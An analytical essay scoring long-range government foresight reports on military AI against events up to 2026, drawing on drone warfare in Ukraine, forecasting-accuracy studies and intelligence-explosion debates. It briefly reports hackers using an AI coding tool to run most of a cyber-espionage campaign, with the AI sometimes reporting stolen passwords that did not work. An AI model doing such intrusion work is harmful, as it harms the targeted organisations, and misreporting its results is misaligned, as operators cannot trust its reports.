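It also explains some apparent disagreements. NATO's horizon for autonomous systems was 2025, while the NIC wrote a year later that truly autonomous weapons might roam the battlefield by 2040. NATO's category included machines that carry supplies, search for mines or watch a border, whereas the NIC meant weapons that choose whom to kill. An army could have had the first kind in 2025 and still be arguing about the second in 2040.

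A technology report dates when something works, while a general report is about when it changes the world. Testing, budgets, training, law and politics come between the two. If image recognition for drones matures in 2028, a government might take three years to approve a purchase and the factory four more to equip the army. The technologist's date of 2028 and the planner's date of 2035 can then both be right.

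*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the 2025 edition for treating technology as an outside force that acts on politics, when culture, politics and institutions also shape technology. This is a little unfair, because one of the STO's main judgements is that rivalry between states will drive new technology and new technology will drive rivalry. The criticism would apply better to a table of readiness levels, which records how close a technology is to working but not whether anyone will pay for it.

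But purpose can't explain why NATO's own dates moved. The 2020 and 2023 editions had the same purpose and the same lead author, yet the date for the most advanced AI moved by at least five years. Better explanations are the change of definition, the new survey and the people who happened to answer it. Purpose also doesn't explain why the boldest public claim about AI comes from FOEs 2040, which doesn't grade technologies. If technology reports naturally expected faster progress than general ones, NATO's scientists should have made such a claim first.

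The date of the evidence fits the pattern better. Most of the research behind GST 7 and NATO's 2023 survey predated ChatGPT, and both documents were cautious about advanced AI. NATO's 2025 report drew on material from 2024 and no longer called AGI unlikely. FOEs 2040 was published almost a year later and was the least cautious. But with so few documents, one bold author in the Ministry of Defence could account for that last change.

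## How have the reports' expectations held up by late 2026?

By late 2026, most of the checkable developments the reports expected in AI warfare had happened or were well under way, several of them more than a decade early. The clearest mistake was about defence budgets. The overall record is less impressive than it sounds, because the reports mostly described what "could" happen, and such statements are hard to get wrong.

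### Scoring the word "could"

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) wrote in 2021 that autonomous lethal weapons could roam the battlefield by 2040. Because this forecast states only a possibility, it would hold whether armies had fielded thousands of these weapons in 2022 or had none in 2041. The NIC's firmer forecast that AI "will confer strong advantages" on countries that build it into their armed forces is also hard to score, because the NIC gave no measure of "strong".

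A simple rule is to score only claims that have a date or describe an event that people who disagree about AI could both check. Under this rule, "could happen by 2040" counts as a forecast that the event will happen by 2040. This is a little unfair to the authors, but otherwise there would be almost nothing to score.

A claim is "met early" if the event happened well before its predicted date or the end of the report's horizon. It is "on course" if part of it has happened, and "still open" if there is little evidence yet and plenty of time left. It is "contradicted" if events have gone against it, and "untestable" if no event could show it to be wrong.

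The table also separates what AI can do from what armed forces do with it.

| Claim, shortened | Report | Concerns | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques for confusing an enemy's AI emerge by 2040 | *Global Trends 2040* | Military use | Met early |
| Autonomous lethal weapons choose their own targets by 2040 | *The Future of the Battlefield* | Military use | On course |
| Drones in a swarm communicate and change tactics | *The Future of the Battlefield* | Both | Met early, on a small scale |
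| AI-derived military decisions use satellite data in real time by 2040 | *The Future of the Battlefield* | Military use | Met early |
| The advantage shifts from hiding to searching by 2040 | *The Future of the Battlefield* | Both | On course on land, still open at sea |
| Wars become deadlier but not necessarily decisive | *The Future of the Battlefield* | Military use | Untestable |
| Cheap massed drones overwhelm defences | GST 6 | Military use | On course |
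| AI carries out cyberattacks and finds new weaknesses | GST 6 | Both | Met early |
| World defence spending continues to fall | GST 6 | Neither | Contradicted |
| AI surpasses people on image-based tasks by 2030 | GST 7 | Capability | Met early |
| AI can write its own code or develop itself, in the longer term | GST 7 | Capability | Met early for code |

Somebody else could easily pick eleven different claims, so six out of eleven is not a success rate. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting and noticed that people who believe in it tend to list a few forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly.

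### Drones that choose and drones that cooperate

Much of the autonomy in Ukraine covers only the end of a drone's flight. A pilot flies the drone by radio, finds a vehicle and marks it on a screen. Software then keeps the vehicle in view and steers into it, even if a jammer cuts the link. The drone software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits that do this by the end of the year. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that year that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the higher rate, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

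A person still picks the target in these attacks, so they don't meet the NIC's description. A Russian drone called the V2U comes closer. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. If so, a weapon of the kind the NIC described was in combat 15 years before 2040. But Ukraine is an interested party, and examining a captured drone doesn't reveal how often V2Us have attacked without a pilot's approval. A single model also doesn't amount to autonomous weapons roaming the battlefield, so "on course" seems fairer than "met early".

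The evidence on swarms is better. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and the drones coordinated which would strike and when. These groups are very small for swarms, but they cooperate in the way the NIC described as a future possibility in 2021.

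The very large attacks involved much less cooperation. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, most of which followed routes their crews had set before launch. Ukraine's air force said it had stopped 747 of them, or 92%, but drones still struck more than 30 places. The defences were badly stretched but did not collapse, so the GST 6 claim about cheap drones overwhelming defences has proved only partly correct.

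Armies also found ways to confuse the other side's software. Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many image recognition programs have trouble identifying an aircraft covered in tyres. The National Intelligence Council had thought such techniques likely to emerge by 2040, but probably didn't expect them to use such simple, common materials.

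### Searching, hiding and winning

The National Intelligence Council thought the advantage might shift by 2040 from those who hide to the "seekers". On land it was already shifting in 2025, when drones made it dangerous to drive a vehicle within about 15 to 20 km of the front in Ukraine. Soldiers often had to walk to their positions in groups of two or three.

Yet both sides still surprised each other. In August 2024, Ukraine assembled thousands of troops near the border and invaded Russia's Kursk region, although Russia had drones and satellites. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in wooden cabins on lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and attacked the bombers parked there. Searchers seem to have gained most where they know roughly where to look. A drone crew watching one road will notice a tank, but finding the hidden drones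 would have meant checking every lorry in Siberia, which nobody was doing.

The claim is still unsettled at sea. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2018 that the oceans might in theory become transparent, but no country has publicly shown that it can reliably track an enemy's missile submarines. A navy that could do so would have strong reason to keep it secret, so outsiders may not find out until later.

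The war in Ukraine also looks like a good example of the NIC's deadly but indecisive war, but it isn't evidence for the NIC's claim, which would have fitted a quick Russian victory just as well. The war passed its fourth anniversary in February 2026, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January that the two sides had suffered up to 1.8 million casualties. A stronger claim, such as "most wars between states with modern drones will last more than a year", could be disputed, because in 2025 alone India and Pakistan fought for four days and Israel and Iran for twelve.

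### Targeting, command and cyberattacks

Some armed forces now routinely use AI to help choose targets. Moore told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The software was part of Project Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen. NATO bought a version for its military headquarters in March 2025. The National Intelligence Council had expected AI-derived decisions to draw on satellite data in real time by 2040, and this happened at least 14 years sooner.

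There is much less public evidence of AI in command. According to Bloomberg, a program that Central Command tested in 2023 or early 2024 often did worse than people at recommending the order of attack and the best weapon to use. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no government has said that it lets AI direct a campaign, which GST 6 raised as a possibility in 2018.

Cyber operations have changed faster, much as the Ministry of Defence expected in 2018. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its coding program, Claude Code, to target about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the hackers worked for the Chinese state and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, including scanning networks, writing code to break into them and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each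 operation.

Most of the break-ins failed, and the AI sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. The hackers also relied largely on standard tools. However, in 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep had already found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. AI could therefore search for weaknesses and discover new ones about 25 years before GST 6's horizon of 2050.

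### Why capability and use move at different speeds

The forecast about images in the UK Ministry of Defence's *GST 7* was already out of date when the report appeared, at least by the usual test. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, also says that AI matched or surpassed people at image recognition in 2015.

GST 7 treated AI that writes its own code as a distant prospect, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in 2025 that the program wrote about 80% of its own code. GST 7 also mentioned AI that develops itself, which is a higher standard because an AI can write nearly all the code for its successor while people still decide what to build and whether to release it.

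These advances reached armed forces at very different speeds. Image recognition passed the human benchmark in 2015. The Pentagon was using it on drone video by 2017, and it was reportedly used in a large wave of air strikes in 2024. Claude Code became available in February 2025, and Anthropic caught the hackers using it seven months later.

Hackers can adopt a new AI capability quickly because they need no factory, trained crews or permission from the supplier's government, and they can retry a failed attack the same afternoon. An air force takes longer because it has to connect targeting software to its aircraft and weapons, then complete the usual testing, training and legal review. Terminal guidance for drones was faster to adopt than air force targeting software but slower than hacking tools, because Ukraine could add a cheap computer to drones it was already making by the million. It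 is therefore hard to predict when a new AI capability will reach the battlefield without knowing what kind of equipment it needs.

### The forecast that failed

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in GST 6 (2018) that global defence spending had been declining since 1960 and was likely to keep falling. In 2024, the ministry reported that spending had grown by 19% between 2013 and 2022, to a record $2,240 billion, so it had already been rising for years when GST 6 came out.

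GST 6 may have been referring to military spending as a share of the economy, which had fallen a long way since the 1960s. That share also rose, from 2.1% of world output in 2018 to 2.5% in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Elsewhere, GST 6 makes an exception for countries facing "a clear and present threat", which Russia's invasion of Ukraine created in 2022, but the forecast in its chapter on conflict doesn't include that exception.

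The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Dynamics*, a chapter of *Global Trends 2040*, was more accurate about the underlying politics. Less than a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, it judged that the risk of war between states was likely to rise.

### How accurate are 20-year forecasts of military technology?

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found that forecasters in the 1990s were right about three-quarters of the time. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020. They chose a think tank report, a magazine article, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the papers of an Army study group and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these sources, such as "A tank munition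 will be laser-guided".

Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". At least four of them assessed each statement, for a total of 637 assessments. A technology counted as real if any developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests, if someone was selling it, or if an army was using it, even experimentally. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

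The average score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by subject.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

Together, the 38 statements about information technology had an average score of 0.87, and the 43 about physical technology had an average of 0.65. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 attempts, or about once in 29 if only scores above one half count as correct. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result from an earlier study by Richard Albright. About 80% of the forecasts made in 1967 about computers and communications in 2000 had come true, compared with less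 than half of those in other fields.

This is encouraging for forecasts of military AI, which is mostly information technology. But part of the gap comes from forecasters contradicting each other. O'Hanlon expected that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have laser weapons by 2020, while two other sources expected aircraft to shoot each other down with lasers. O'Hanlon and Peters also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. These statements are all among the nine about weapons for targets in sight, and at most one side of each disagreement could be entirely right.

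Some of the forecasts were also very easy. Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s, so the statement about tank munitions was already true when it was made. The study does not compare the forecasts with a simple list of the technologies in laboratories at the time, as a fair test would.

How the two researchers prepared the statements matters even more for judging foresight reports. They left out anything too vague to assess, such as a "growing role of information", and removed the caveats from the rest, so "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". Most sentences in *Global Trends* and GST would be too vague to include, and removing the caveats from the others would turn cautious possibilities into bold predictions.

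The standard for success was also low in one respect, because it did not require armies to have adopted the technology. Of the eight assessors whose scores appear for the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six called it entirely true. Yet eight years later, unmanned tanks had played almost no part in the war in Ukraine. Kott and Perconti chose this standard deliberately, since armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon. It works well for judging capability, but a planner who wants to know which weapons the enemy will actually use needs a different test.

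Other studies give much lower figures. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarise, found that only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39% of those for shorter periods. Each forecast had to name a year, and it succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2020 for 2040 would succeed only if the event happened between 2034 and 2046.

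By that rule, a forecast fails if the event comes too soon. The GST 7 forecast about images, made in 2024 for 2030, would be met only if AI overtook people between 2028 and 2032, but AI did so in 2015. A forecast marked "met early" was right that something would happen by a certain date, but it can mislead readers who took the date as a guide to how long they had.

### What the forecasters missed

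A study of forecasts can't measure what the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon nobody foresaw as from buying one that doesn't work.

The best-known omission in *Global Trends* is the attack of 11 September 2001. According to The Washington Times (2012), the edition released the previous winter said that terrorists would continue to attack American military and diplomatic buildings abroad, but did not mention al-Qaeda or an attack on American soil. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told the newspaper that analysts clearly saw the threat from such groups growing in the 1990s, but lacked the imagination to see where it might lead.

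Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine are a smaller example. From 2024, both sides flew large numbers of drones that trail a thin glass fibre back to the pilot, so the control link can't be jammed. *The Future of the Battlefield* doesn't mention them. Jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones more autonomy, and fibre is another way around it. An author who had correctly predicted both better AI and heavier jamming could still have overestimated how quickly armies would need autonomous drones.

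### Horowitz and Tetlock's criticism

In a September 2012 Foreign Policy article, "Trending Upward", Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, both then professors at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known case for scoring *Global Trends*. They were sceptical about its horizon of 15 to 20 years. In a passage that appears in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they wrote that most experts trying to predict events five years ahead do only slightly better than "dart-throwing chimps".

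One of their examples was the first edition's forecast that North Korea would change so much by 2010 that military tension on the peninsula would disappear. Instead, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The same edition correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but this hardly shows foresight of the American invasion that removed him.

Experts barely beat chance over five years in Tetlock's research but scored 0.76 over more than 20 years in Kott and Perconti's. The two studies asked very different questions. Tetlock asked experts about politics and economics, where a single election or coup can change the answer. Military technology develops slowly, and a prototype that works rarely stops working. Tetlock also compared the experts with chance and with simple statistical rules. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's professional journal, also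 finds that people's predictions are on average not much better than chance or such rules, but adds that this doesn't make most intelligence estimates wrong.

Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the NIC to state explicit probabilities that could be tested later. For example, if the NIC gave each of 50 events a 30% chance, about 15 of them should happen. No single event could prove the forecasts wrong, but if 35 happened, the NIC would know that its probabilities had been far too low and could look for the reason before writing the next edition.

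### Should anyone score foresight at all?

The bodies that published these reports would object to judging them by how well they predicted events. The UK Ministry of Defence's GST 6 says it "does not attempt to predict the future (it cannot)" and asks readers to be open to "possibility not probability". The National Intelligence Council calls its five scenarios for 2040 only "plausible". In the foreword to the ministry's *FOEs 2040*, Air Vice-Marshal Mark Ridgway argues that understanding how the future could plausibly unfold still has significant value, despite deep uncertainty.

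On this view, a report succeeds if its readers make better plans, even if the events it describes never happen. Some of the benefit may come before anyone reads the report. The forecasting researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright, whom Kott and Perconti cite, suggest that the agreement people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than its accuracy. Horowitz and Tetlock accepted part of this argument. Giddy Minds' *analyzing the future* (2012), a personal blog, quotes them as saying that the *Global Trends* exercises have value even if they improve knowledge of the future only minimally.

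*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…*, a reply to their article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, raises a different problem, which is that a government that acts on a forecast may change the future and so make the forecast wrong. If a report warns of a famine and ministers prevent it by filling the grain stores, the warning will look mistaken. The reply also doubts that small gains in accuracy would help much in a world that keeps getting more complicated.

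The point about famine is good, but it applies better to some subjects than others. A British report can do little to stop Russia from building autonomous drones, and nothing the Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 could have affected what AI could already do with images in 2015. Readers can reasonably expect claims about the state of technology to be accurate.

The reply about possibility and probability is also weaker than it looks, because the reports also make forecasts, such as "likely to continue to fall" and "AI will confer strong advantages". A planner has to treat such sentences as forecasts or ignore them. It would make sense to score these but not the scenarios, since nobody expects all five to happen. The scenarios need a different test, such as whether officials who used them changed a plan and were later glad they had.

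No one has studied the question very thoroughly. James Wirtz and Roger George, who looked back at the 2008 edition of *Global Trends*, write in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) that scholars and intelligence officers have spent relatively little time on why some long-range estimates succeed and others fail, and why important developments go unnoticed.

Tetlock's later work with the psychologist Barbara Mellers showed that training, teamwork and regular scoring could make forecasters considerably more accurate, but most of their questions could be answered within about a year, and the same methods may not work over 20 years. Open Philanthropy points out that the ideal experiment would test several methods on many long-range forecasts, which means waiting at least ten years for the results. Horowitz and Tetlock thought the NIC should try to improve even if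 it was 80 or 90% sure that it couldn't. A ten-year trial begun when they wrote, in 2012, would have produced results in 2022.

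## Do the methods favour a picture of gradual change?

The methods partly favour a picture of gradual change. Armed forces change slowly, which justifies a good deal of caution about how soon they will use AI. But it doesn't justify the reports' caution about what AI will be able to do, some of which probably comes from the way officials gather, review and sort their findings.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because either could produce the same sentence. When DCDC wrote in 2024 that military transitions "are likely to be gradual", it may have been right about armies, or the sentence may be what remained after years of drafting and rounds of comments. Looking at where the reports went wrong, and at what people using other methods say about the same subject, helps to distinguish the two.

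### Slow armies and famous weapons

Military equipment takes a long time to buy and stays in use for a long time. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52 bombers, the last of which left the factory in 1962, into the 2050s. AI that arrives in 2035 will have to work alongside a lot of equipment that armed forces already own.

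The Ministry of Defence's FOEs 2040 suggests that keeping and adapting some of these legacy systems may "remain a source of advantage". A wired field telephone, for example, is slow but cannot be hacked from another continent. The report also suggests that armies may come to want forces with spare and even redundant parts, although this would look inefficient in accounting terms.

Famous weapons have also often mattered less than people expected. Germany's V-2 rocket was decades ahead of its time, but it did little to slow the Allies, and more people died building it than in its attacks. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone became famous in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, but flew far fewer strikes once Russia had organised its air defences. Small drones costing a few hundred pounds mattered much more. A planner who correctly doubted the TB2 in 2022 would have been wrong to extend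 that doubt to drones in general.

Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick. Someone arguing for rapid change could point out that the United States bombed Hiroshima about three years after starting the Manhattan Project.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more careful argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI will transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI comes into use decades after its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. An air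 force that wants AI to choose targets faces much the same obstacles as a hospital, including the question of who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

This argument supports the foresight reports less than it first appears to. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and once they identify a bottleneck, they ask whether anyone can remove it. Regulators could redesign clinical trials, and a government at war can rewrite its procurement rules in days. To conclude that change will be gradual, a report needs to assess whether the obstacles can be removed, as well as list them.

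### What if AI speeds up its own development?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the opposing case. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote it with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others. In an intelligence explosion, as the paper defines it, AI takes over the work of improving AI, and advances that would have taken years then take months or less.

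They describe a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, and do it faster, so they produce still better systems. The loop can run on software improvements alone, without waiting for new chip factories, and a company can put an improved system to work on the next one almost immediately. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at this research, and if it costs about as much to run as in 2026, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

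The loop speeds up or dies out depending on *r*, the returns to research effort. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If *r* is below 1, this effect dominates and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if *r* is above 1, it accelerates.

Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability takes 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight months and the tenth about two weeks. All ten take just over three years and produce a thousandfold improvement. If every doubling took a year, the same improvement would take ten years.

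Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times its 2026 rate within about 18 months.

The estimates of *r* rest on limited data. Experiments need computing power, and if they need more of it as the largest systems grow, a software-only explosion may be impossible. Training a new system can also take three months, however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues discuss these problems and call the evidence mixed.

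The two groups also cite different results. Chan and colleagues point to an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop, and to Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and their expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks with answers that can be checked than at other tasks. If so, the loop could speed up the parts of research that a computer can check but stall on the rest.

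### Would faster research mean faster armies?

Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. But they concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

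AI that speeds up research would shorten development much more for some weapons than for others. Suppose a new missile takes three years of research and seven years of testing, building a factory and training crews. AI that does the research ten times faster would cut the total by about a quarter, from ten years to 7.3. A hacking tool might need ten months of research and one month for approval, and the same AI would cut that total from eleven months to two.

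Procurement may not be the only route to military power either. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, considers whether the leading country in AI could dominate the others through economic growth alone. Such a country might not need new weapons until it was already far richer than its rivals.

So ships, aircraft and tanks may change gradually while cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning change quickly. If so, any single statement about the pace of military change would be wrong about one of these groups. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Even if that date is ten years too early, AI would reach this point before 2040, within the period that most of the recent reports cover.

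Slow procurement also can't explain the reports' mistakes about AI itself. In 2015, software could already do with photographs what GST 7 forecast for 2030, and no purchasing process had delayed it. If slow procurement were the whole explanation, the reports would describe rapid progress in laboratories and slow adoption by the armed forces, but GST 7 described slow progress in both.

### Drafts, averages and reviewers

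The simplest procedural explanation is that the reports take a long time to draft. If a technology's performance doubles every year, a report based on three-year-old evidence describes systems with an eighth of the performance of those available when it is published.

But delay favours a picture of gradual change only when the subject is speeding up. It can also preserve enthusiasm that has since faded. The AI passage in GST 7, for example, discusses jobs in virtual worlds and virtual holidays in space. These were fashionable subjects in 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta, but much less so by 2024.

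Broad consultation can have a similar effect when experts disagree. If half of them expect a development in 2030 and the other half in 2060, a drafter looking for common ground may write "towards the middle of the century", which none of them believes. A planner who reads this does not learn the most useful fact, which is that informed people disagree by thirty years.

Review can also favour a picture of gradual change by filtering out startling claims. Suppose ten bodies comment on a draft, and each has a 10% chance of insisting that a startling sentence be removed and a 1% chance of insisting that a dull one be. The startling sentence would survive about 35% of the time and the dull one about 90%, even though no individual reviewer is especially timid. These numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens without seeing the drafts and comments.

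Some of the evidence contradicts the idea that larger groups make more cautious claims. FOEs 2040 kept its line about superintelligence even though more than a dozen official bodies helped with the report. Reding and Eaton wrote NATO's 2020 assessment as a pair and were among the most dismissive of AGI. The age of the evidence seems to matter more than the number of people involved.

### An example with five worlds

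The method behind FOEs 2040 is easier to test because the Ministry of Defence published its rule that a "good bet" must appear in every future. Suppose there are five futures, each with a 20% chance of coming true.

| Invented development | Worlds in which it happens | Chance | Result of counting worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies jam most radio links | All five | 100% | Good bet |
| Private companies run large armed forces | Four | 80% | Probable bet |
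| AI plans campaigns better than any general staff | One | 20% | Not common ground |

The AI planner is certain in one world and absent from the other four, so it has a 20% chance overall but can never count as common ground. Suppose that being unprepared for jamming would cost a country £5 billion and being unprepared for the AI planner would cost £100 billion. The expected loss is then £5 billion from ignoring jamming and £20 billion from ignoring the AI planner.

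The problem is worse if the chance is spread evenly across the worlds. If the AI planner has a 20% chance in each of the five worlds, its overall chance is still 20%, but descriptions of the typical version of each world would all leave it out, and counting worlds would give it no weight. Something with a 60% chance in each world would appear in all five descriptions, so counting worlds would make it look reliable even though it has a 40% chance of never happening.

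The rule removes surprises in both directions, since a halt in AI progress in only one of the worlds wouldn't be common ground either. But AI is unlikely to become much worse than it is now and could become enormously better, so leaving out both extremes understates how much it could change.

The Ministry's category of "high impact, low probability" bets partly solves this, because planners working on AI can use it. The category has evidently worked at least once. None of the five stories in GST 7 includes superintelligence, so the FOEs team must have found the idea elsewhere, presumably in its horizon scan or workshops, and kept it.

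The list is still an incomplete solution, because somebody has to think of a development before it can be included, and a busy official may treat a 20% chance labelled "low probability" like a 1% chance. The list seems to have six entries. If each independently had a 10% chance of coming true, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. It would therefore be unwise for an official to ignore the whole list, even if they could reasonably ignore any single entry.

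### Starting from superintelligence

Dear's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* takes nearly the opposite approach. He begins with the arrival of advanced AI and then asks what war would look like from 2035 to 2050. Dear, who runs an AI start-up, wrote the paper in 2024 for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technology and national security. SCSP published it as his own view.

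His dates come mostly from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In September 2024 its forecasts were for a weak form of AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032. For many other claims he gives his own probability in brackets. He sees a 95% chance that AI will remain humanity's servant, and a 40% chance that during the period countries will stop depending on people to create wealth and fill their armed forces.

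Dear expects machines to lead all decisions about war, with people setting the goals and limits. Frontline sensors would send data to automated laboratories, which would design a better drone before the battle ended. He thinks people will slow machines down in command, as they already do in chess. If he is right, one of the Ministry's good bets, that people and AI together will outperform either alone, is wrong.

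Yet much of Dear's picture of war is familiar. If only one side had superintelligence, he thinks it would be almost sure to win. If both sides had it, he expects wars to be as long, uncertain and bloody as before, and he puts a 90% probability on the "knock-out blow" remaining an illusion. Nuclear weapons would still deter, because a country losing to a superintelligent opponent could still strike back out of spite. The NIC reached a similar conclusion about long wars without assuming anything like superintelligence. Starting from advanced AI changed Dear's view of who runs a war much more than his view of how wars end.

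The paper also contains two mistakes. Dear writes that by 2050 countries and companies will be "populating galaxies with AI-agents", but light takes tens of thousands of years to reach the nearest galaxy. He also cites a survey of AI researchers as giving even odds of human-level AI by 2040, thirteen years earlier than the previous survey's 2060. Thirteen years before 2060 is 2047, which is near the end of the period he covers instead of near the beginning. A committee would probably have caught both mistakes, but it might also have removed the material on superintelligence.

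### Asking the experts one by one

A survey avoids the negotiation over wording because everyone answers alone. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published one in July 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that CFR received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, though only 237 people completed every section.

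Respondents used a slider to answer the main question, which was whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46% leaned towards a few and 54% towards many. Only 10% chose a position near the middle, making it the least common view, but an official looking for a consensus might well have written that the capability will be "moderately concentrated".

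Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the split comes from two incompatible views of the technology. In the first, better AI keeps requiring more data and computing power, so only a few can afford it. In the second, a breakthrough makes it small and cheap. A defence planner would have to watch two rivals in the first case and everyone in the second.

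The respondents agreed more on other subjects. Over 80% expected weak international coordination of AI rules, and 75% expected companies and other non-state groups to gain power relative to states. They also thought building AI into military systems made a war between great powers more likely, through loss of control, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions.

In its survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) didn't ask when AI will reach a particular level, so the results don't show how fast respondents expect it to advance. CFR told them as background that by 2035 the frontier "will have advanced considerably", then asked who will have the technology and who will govern it. CFR's four possible futures differ in the same two ways, just as the worlds in *Global Trends 2040* and GST 7 differ in their politics.

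The choice of experts also affected the answers. CFR recruited from its own members and partner institutes. Among respondents, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, and 41% of those who gave an age were at least 65. Only 32% of this oldest group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If the two groups had swapped sizes, a very slim majority of respondents would have expected concentration, reversing the headline finding.

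The Atlantic Council did ask about a date. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of 447 strategists and foresight practitioners surveyed in November and December 2025 expected AGI by 2036. This is probably the best evidence that procedure matters, because the respondents do similar work to the people who write government reports but answered privately. By contrast, the Ministry's lists of bets for 2040 mention AGI only as something that superintelligence might replace, in an entry marked "low probability". The comparison is imperfect because the Atlantic Council surveyed its own network, not the officials themselves, and most of the research for GST 7 was three years older.

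Other experts might have rejected the Atlantic Council's question about AGI. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) describes a discussion in which participants from government and universities criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with unclear timelines and no clear idea of what winning would mean. The Atlantic Council defined AGI for its respondents as an AI that matches or exceeds people "across any task", so at least they were all answering the same question.

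### What would better methods cost?

A team could write scenarios that vary AI capability, with some worlds in which AI improves slowly and others in which it overtakes people. This would do the most to fix the problem with common ground, because a conclusion would have to hold across different kinds of AI as well as different kinds of politics. It would also make the report longer, since each new question multiplies the number of worlds. A shorter version would keep the existing worlds and test only the good bets against much stronger AI. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. These need fewer pages but a lot of senior people's time, and players who have never seen an intelligence explosion may act out whatever the organisers believe.

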